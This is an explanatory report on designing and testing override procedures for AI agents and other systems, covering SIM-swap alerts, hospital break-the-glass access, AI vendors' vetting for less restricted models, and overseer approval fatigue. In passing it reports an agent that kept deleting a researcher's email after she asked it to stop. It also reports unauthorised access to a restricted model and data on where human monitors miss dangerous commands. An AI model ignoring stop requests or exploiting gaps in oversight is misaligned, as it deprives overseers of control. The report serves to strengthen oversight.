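Genuine customers will also trigger alerts by forgetting their PINs. If one in five does so, and one caller in 10,000 is an impostor, a carrier would send about 2,000 alerts about customers' own calls for each alert about an impostor. A security team could not investigate them all, but false alarms matter much less when the alerts go to customers. Each customer receives only the alerts for his own account, knows at once whether he has just called, and can dismiss a false alarm after a glance at his phone. The remaining risk is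 that someone repeatedly fails on purpose until the owner stops reading the alerts.

The FCC's draft order included alerts for failed checks on SIM-swap requests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) reported that the final order dropped them and that the FCC moved the proposal to a further round of consultation. Carriers had argued that they often do not know what a caller wants until the caller has passed the check, so they cannot tell which failures concern a SIM swap. They also said failures would be hard to track across platforms, though the FCC was not persuaded that this was impossible.

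In its Federal Register notice that December, the FCC asked whether carriers should send an alert after every failure, only after several, or only when they reasonably suspect fraud. It also asked how many failures should count as several, and how carriers could count them across phone calls, apps and websites. EPIC supported the alerts. The period for replies ended on 12 February 2024, and the question still seems to be open. The 2023 rules, whose dates the FCC announced in November 2026, do not require an alert.

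An alert also works only if someone acts on the reply. EPIC cites two cases in which AT&T did not prevent the fraud even though the targeted customer had contacted the company. It describes another case in which a hacker tried to move 40 accounts to the same device. No single customer could have seen that pattern, so that alert needed to go to AT&T's own security staff.

Occasionally, the registered owner is the wrong person to alert. The US Safe Connections Act lets a survivor of domestic violence have their phone line separated from an account that an abuser may control, and the FCC's alert rule makes an exception where that law requires one. A company could face a similar problem if an employee asked for an AI system to be stopped because their manager was misusing it. An automatic alert to the manager would expose the employee and give the manager time to hide evidence.

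### Limits, logs and what nobody can undo

If every earlier defence fails, the loss depends on how much the override permits and for how long. A narrow override for the wholesaler would release one payment of a stated amount to one account. Bybit's wallet shows the danger of a broad one, since it accepted instructions far beyond the transfers the company needed.

An expiry date limits how long an impostor can keep a safeguard exemption, provided that the reviewer really checks each renewal. Suppose an impostor has obtained an exemption that lasts 30 days. If he passes each renewal with probability *r*, he keeps it for 30 ÷ (1 − *r*) days on average. That is about 33 days if the reviewer looks at each case afresh and passes 10% of impostors, but 600 days if the reviewer approves 95% of renewals out of habit. Genuine holders may lose access halfway through urgent work if they forget to renew,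 so the company should remind them well before the expiry date.

To reverse a bad override, the company has to know what happened, and an intruder or a bribed overseer has a reason to alter the record. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. The software calculates a short code, called a fingerprint, from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone edits an entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. That person could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside that person's control, such as an auditor. The log cannot prevent a bad override or show whether an entry was true when it was written.

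Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, can fully restore a setting but cannot undo what people did while the setting was wrong.

| Override | What the organisation can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a held payment | The bank may recall money still in the receiving account | Money that the thief has withdrawn or moved on |
| New login for an employee | Cancel the login and close open sessions | Copies of files that the intruder has taken |
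| SIM swap | Return the number to the owner's card | Sign-ins and transfers made with intercepted codes |
| Safeguard exemption | Withdraw it | Whatever the model has already produced for the holder |
| Permission to delete data | Restore a backup, if one exists | Anything added since the last backup |
| Emergency stop | Restart the system | Lost hours, or harm to people who depended on it |

How quickly a change can be reversed matters as much as whether it can be reversed at all. The FCC requires carriers to record the number of fraudulent SIM changes and the average time they take to fix them. If criminals empty accounts within minutes, even a carrier that returned every number within an hour would be too slow for many victims.

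A company can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible for a while. It can move deleted files to a store that it empties after 30 days, or send a payment to an account that the supplier cannot withdraw from until Monday. If it cannot do this, it has to carry out the checks before the action.

### Breaking the glass in hospitals

A doctor treating an unconscious stranger cannot wait 24 hours for permission to read the patient's record. Hospitals therefore have an emergency procedure, called break-the-glass, that lets staff open the record immediately and has the access reviewed afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports that most electronic record systems have this procedure.

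The procedure is also known as self-authorisation, which is a more exact name. The doctor has already signed in, so she skips authorisation but not authentication. The hospital knows whose account opened the record and whom to ask about it. A company that let any caller skip the identity check by declaring an emergency would have the speed of the hospital procedure without the authentication that makes review possible.

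Hospitals rely heavily on that review. A draft standard from ISO, the international standards body, treats analysis of the access logs as the main control in emergencies that the hospital's policy did not foresee. This can work if emergencies are rare, but the evidence suggests that staff use the exception routinely. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital system's logs and found the exceptions too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* summarises a Norwegian study in which 12,298 health workers, about 45% of the system's users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by self-authorisation.

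Most of that use may have been legitimate. Patients move between departments, and many people treat them, so no list of permissions can anticipate everyone who will need a record. But reviewing every use is impractical. At five minutes each, 50,000 records would take more than 4,000 hours to review, or over two years for one full-time employee, and the few improper uses would look much like the thousands of proper ones.

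A trial at a large US academic medical centre provides better evidence on the effect of a prompt response. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom a monitoring system had caught opening patients' records without permission. Of these, 219, selected at random, received an email that night saying that they had opened a record with no known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email. Over the seven months of the study, 4 of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

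The difference is very large for one email, especially since the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended. It also suggests that a log deters few people if nobody acts on it. Speed probably mattered, since 88 of the unwarned group's 326 repeat violations came within ten days of the first violation, before a monthly review would have found it.

The trial covered only one hospital and did not test break-the-glass access specifically. It measured repeat offences, so it cannot show whether warnings discourage the first one, and it counted only violations that the monitoring system detected. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells such monitoring. The employees were real staff with jobs to lose, whereas an impostor using a stolen login would not care about a warning. The email could still help then, because the real employee would read about a record they had never opened.

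Hospitals can also make review easier by reducing the number of non-urgent overrides. Many wards keep medicines in automated cabinets, which normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the order. A nurse can override the cabinet and skip this check when a patient needs the drug at once. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides for drugs that nobody needed urgently. The causes included poor training, confusion about which overrides the hospital permitted, and queues at the cabinet.

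More warnings would do little to shorten a queue. One study in the review proposed making access depend on the medical reason for the override, which would also show administrators why nurses override. If most overrides are due to late prescriptions, the hospital can get doctors to write them earlier, and reviewers can focus on the remaining overrides.

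## Designing and testing an override procedure for an AI system

Suppose the food wholesaler's operations desk receives three calls about its payment agent in one week. A warehouse worker says the agent is paying the same invoices over and over, and asks the desk to stop it. The duty manager asks the desk to release a held payment of $40,000 for an emergency repair to the cold store. A consultant, who says she works for the company's accountants, asks for a month's exemption from the safeguard that holds payments to new bank accounts for review, while she moves supplier records to a new system. Any of the three may be an impostor, so the desk has to decide how much proof to demand from each.

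### When to grant a request

Let *g* be the probability that a request is genuine, given everything the desk knows. Let *L* be the loss from granting a false request and *C* the cost of refusing a genuine one. Granting the request costs (1 − *g*) × *L* on average, and refusing it costs *g* × *C*. Granting is cheaper when

(1 − *g*) × *L* < *g* × *C*, which rearranges to *g* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *C*).

A false stop would delay some payments by a few hours, at a cost of $1,000. If the desk ignored a genuine warning, the agent might pay out another $100,000 overnight. Releasing the repair payment to a thief would lose $40,000, while refusing the real duty manager would force him to rent refrigerated lorries for $10,000. An impostor with a month-long exemption could take $1,000,000, but refusing the real consultant would cost only $1,000 in extra clerical work. (All these figures are invented.)

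| Request | *L* | *C* | Grant if *g* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | $1,000 | $100,000 | about 1% |
| Release the held payment | $40,000 | $10,000 | 80% |
| Lift the hold for a month | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 99.9% |

The desk should therefore stop the agent even if the caller is probably lying, but refuse the exemption even if the caller is 99% likely to be genuine. Nobody can work out *g* during a phone call, so managers have to estimate *L* and *C* in advance and turn each threshold into a fixed set of checks.

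A caller can lower the threshold by exaggerating *C*. If the duty manager says no lorries are available and $160,000 of stock will spoil, the threshold for releasing the payment falls from 80% to 20%. An impostor has a strong incentive to make such a claim, so the desk should count only the costs it can confirm for itself, for instance by reading the cold store's temperature sensor.

*L* also has to include losses to outsiders, because an AI developer that lifts safeguards for an impostor may lose much less than the impostor's victims do. If the developer counted only $10,000 of a $1,000,000 loss, it would accept any applicant who was more than 91% likely to be genuine.

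### When a check is worth making

The desk can often gather more evidence before it decides. Suppose 10% of each kind of request are false, and a check stops 90% of impostors but refuses 2% of genuine callers. The table shows the average loss per request under three policies.

| Request | Grant everyone | Refuse everyone | Grant only to those who pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | $100 | $90,000 | $1,810 |
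| Release the held payment | $4,000 | $9,000 | $580 |
| Lift the hold for a month | $100,000 | $900 | $10,018 |

The check is clearly worthwhile for the payment. For the stop, it costs 18 times as much as granting every request, because blocking a few genuine warnings costs far more than preventing false stops saves.

The check is too weak for the exemption, and the company would do better to refuse everyone. Refusing everyone is realistic because the consultant can do her work with the hold in place. A stricter check that turned away 20% of genuine applicants would be better than refusing everyone only if it let through fewer than 0.72% of impostors.

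### Why stopping should be easier than loosening

Different figures would give different thresholds, but the pattern is common. Stopping an agent usually returns a company to the way it worked before it had the agent, with some delay. Loosening a safeguard allows new harm, which the company may be unable to undo. More people should therefore be able to stop an agent than to loosen its limits, and stopping it should require less proof.

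False stops can also do serious harm. If the wholesaler's agent also controlled the cooling in the cold store, a false stop might spoil $200,000 of stock, and the threshold for stopping would rise from 1% to 67%. In a hospital or a power grid the damage could be much worse, and an attacker could use an easily triggered stop to cause an outage. Even $1,000 false stops add up, since a hundred of them cost as much as one ignored warning.

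It is usually better to make the stop less harmful than to make it harder to get. The agent could finish the payment it is making and hold the rest. The cooling could fall back to a fixed temperature that needs no agent. After several false stops, the desk could suspend only the work the caller complains about while somebody checks the payment log. Some systems, such as one that adjusts a patient's ventilator, have no safe state to return to. For those, the company should limit the stop to trained people on site, who can take over by hand.

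Stopping an AI system can weaken a safeguard. If the agent screens payments for fraud, an impostor may want it stopped so that his payment goes through unscreened. The company can prevent this by holding payments whenever screening is off. A restart needs more proof than a stop because it restores the agent's ability to act.

### The three requests from claim to notice

The table takes each request through the five stages and gives a possible set of checks.

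| Stage | Stop the agent | Release the held payment | Lift the hold for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Any employee, by name if possible | The duty manager, by name | A named person at a named firm |
| Authentication | After the stop | Security key, or a return call to his registered number | Security key, plus confirmation from the firm on the number in its contract |
| Judgement | Stop if in doubt | Compare the invoice and bank details with the repair firm's contract | Two approvers with separate evidence; ask whether a narrower permission would do |
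| Execution | Finish the current payment, hold the rest | One payment to one account | Listed suppliers only, with a daily limit and an end date |
| Notice | Everyone who can authorise a restart | The duty manager and the finance director | The accountancy firm and the finance director, with a weekly list of payments |

The stop should work even if the agent does not cooperate. The researcher's stop depended on her agent's cooperation, and the agent went on deleting her email. The wholesaler's button should withdraw the agent's access to the bank so that the agent cannot pay anyone.

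For the payment, the main risk after authentication is that the manager approves one thing and the software does another. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if the agent could not have produced the approval itself and it is valid for exactly the action that then runs. The desk also needs someone else to ask when the manager is unavailable. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a route to a backup reviewer, and pausing the agent only for high-risk actions to avoid approval fatigue.

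Waiting three days for the accountants to reply is the cheapest check on the exemption, since the delay costs the company very little. Narrowing the exemption also helps. If a supplier list and a daily limit cut the possible loss from $1,000,000 to $20,000, the threshold falls from 99.9% to about 95%, which ordinary checks are much more likely to reach.

### How AI companies vet applicants for less restricted models

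AI companies now handle many requests like the consultant's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all give vetted customers models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, offering help that defenders need but criminals could misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI run similar programmes for biology.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and applicants must supply more evidence for permission to do more dangerous work.

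| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

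Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a security firm needs a credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation. A smaller firm without one can show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

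Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Evidence is weak if an outsider can create it. Anthropic relies more on trust for an applicant's own security, since organisations attest that they have the required controls. From 15 December 2026, those controls will include phishing-resistant sign-in even at the lowest tier.

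OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, and individuals can apply only for the lower one, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the usual restrictions apply until the user switches on the reduced ones, which keeps the exemption from applying to work that doesn't need it.

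Individual applicants for OpenAI's trusted cyber access go through a government ID check and a bank-style "know your customer" check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to register a hardware security key, a month later than the deadline in press reports. A member who has lost every key can start recovery with a saved code but must then wait 48 hours.

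OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation with the organisation, and their authority to apply on its behalf. An employee of a real laboratory can therefore fail these checks if the laboratory never authorised the application. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect that somebody has misused their access.

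Google vets organisations rather than individuals. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners must use phishing-resistant sign-in, allow only their internal security teams to use the model, and track what those employees do with it.

Refused applicants can still use all three companies' ordinary models, so *C* is low for most of them. It is higher for a hospital's security team during an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that Red Team reviews are running past the two-week target, and applicants it refuses can try again after seven days. At OpenAI, support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. This prevents impostors from persuading staff to reverse a refusal, but it also means that a genuine applicant may never learn what went wrong.

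### What the companies do not disclose

None of these programme pages reports how many applicants the company refused, how many of those were genuine, or how many impostors it later found among its approved users. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports more than 650 Fairwind partners but not how many applied. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the vetting comes close to the 99.9% in the example. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their checks secret, but they could publish error rates without revealing much.

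OpenAI's vetting has gone wrong at least once. The company corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and told their owners to apply again. It has not explained the fault or published the number of accounts. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form for organisations that it doesn't expect its vetting to prevent all misuse.

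Vetting customers also doesn't stop people who get access another way. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. The group got in partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

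### Test calls

A company can test its override procedure by authorising people to attempt impersonation and counting how often they succeed. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with practical tests. An auditor can tick an item such as "there is a stop button" in a minute, but finding out whether overseers notice errors and intervene correctly takes expertise, money and probably several studies. The paper covers overseers' mistakes rather than impostors, but a checklist is equally poor at showing whom the override desk would believe.

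The wholesaler's testers would need a fixed script and a list of facts that an outsider could know. Genuine employees should also make test requests, including some who have left their security key at home, because a desk that refuses everyone would pass a test that used only impostors. When testing the stop procedure, the testers should also measure the time from the call to the agent's last payment.

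If the true impostor acceptance rate is *p*, and the calls are independent, the chance that *n* impostors all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* calls without an acceptance, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance equals 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Calls without an acceptance | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
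| 2,995 | 0.1% |

(The ranges given earlier for the phone carriers left 2.5% at each end. Here the company needs only an upper limit, so the whole 5% goes there.)

Rejecting the impostor in all ten test calls is therefore weak evidence that a desk is safe. Ten calls are quite good at exposing a bad desk, since one that accepts 30% of impostors has a 97% chance of accepting at least one of the ten. A company should probably start with ten or twenty calls and fix any problems they reveal before paying for a larger test.

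To show that the desk accepts fewer than 1% of impostors, the company needs 299 test calls without a single acceptance. If the desk accepts one impostor, the company needs 473 calls in total to support the same conclusion. A desk with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would still have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 calls without a mistake.

The test calls must also be independent, which they are not if a few workers answer them all. Suppose ten workers take 30 calls each. To find the equivalent number of independent calls, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (30 − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same worker. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 calls are equivalent to only 77 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.8%.

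Exemption requests are the hardest to test. The stricter check had to let through fewer than 0.72% of impostors to be better than refusing everyone, and demonstrating that would take 415 false requests in a row with none approved. A company that receives a dozen exemption requests a year can't add 415 false ones without anyone noticing. It has to rely more on keeping each exemption narrow and on software that workers cannot overrule, which engineers can test with thousands of automated commands.

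### Deceiving one's own staff

Test calls deceive people who are doing their jobs, and the company that benefits is also their employer. Someone with authority over the desk should approve the tests in writing. If a contractor employs the workers, it should also give written approval. Managers should tell staff that test calls happen, but not when. This may make workers more careful, but the extra care continues all year if the tests do.

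Testers should not threaten a worker's job or invent a dying relative, even though a real criminal might. The company should therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what a ruthless impostor could achieve. The Princeton researchers accepted the same limitation and called only about accounts their own team had opened. The wholesaler could likewise use the names of managers who have agreed to it, and have the software intercept any approval before money moves. The wholesaler should test stops on a copy of the agent, or at an hour when a real stop would do no damage.

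The company should report results for the desk as a whole and tell each worker about a test call the same day. If it disciplines those who were fooled, their colleagues will protect themselves by refusing more callers. That would lower the impostor acceptance rate and look like progress, but the desk would be more likely to ignore the warehouse worker's warning. Managers can detect this only if they also track how many genuine callers the desk refuses.

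The tests take time from genuine callers as well. At ten minutes each, 299 calls would occupy about 50 hours of the desk's time.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

There appear to be no published field trials of these designs with people who oversee AI systems, so applying them to AI means extrapolating from phone carriers, account recovery and help desks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes most research on AI oversight as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. In a controlled experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), for instance, 22 people oversaw an agent as it encountered manipulative web pages.

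The inference from help-desk work to AI oversight is strongest for authentication, because a caller proves he is the duty manager with the same keys and phone numbers whether he wants a new password or the release of an agent's payment. It is weaker for the judgement stage, because AI oversight differs in speed, volume and technical difficulty.

When a help-desk worker spends fifteen minutes verifying a caller, the delay usually affects one person, but an agent that makes 20 payments a minute makes 300 in that time. This is another reason to stop the agent before verifying the person who asked for the stop. It also limits what a return call can achieve once a harmful action is under way.

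People decide differently when they face many requests. An employee seldom needs a new second factor, but permission prompts from a coding agent are frequent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its agent approve 97% of them. A company blog post by Hyrax describes a test in which Anthropic mixed dangerous commands into the prompts. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (about 14%), while an automated classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If they approved 97% of safe commands, their approval raised the odds that a command was safe by a factor of only about 1.1.

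Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default for many customers, so it had a stake in them. But the decline also appears over longer periods in other data. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Over seven months their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. The agents' code may have improved, though Yu thinks habit under a growing workload fits the evidence better.

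A company could let software screen routine actions and send people only the few that need judgement. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently stop to think about some decisions. But anyone who learns what the automated screen misses can exploit that gap every time.

The largest difference may be how technically difficult the work is. A phone carrier's employee understands what a SIM swap does, but the 17 experienced software developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found code written by agents hard to review, and sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Even a reviewer who understands the finished code may not find the problem there. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without leaving any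 trace in the code.

In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so awareness of the danger had evidently not made them careful. A test of the wholesaler's overseers should therefore include genuine managers asking for harmful actions that look routine, because an overseer can authenticate the caller correctly and still not understand what he is approving.
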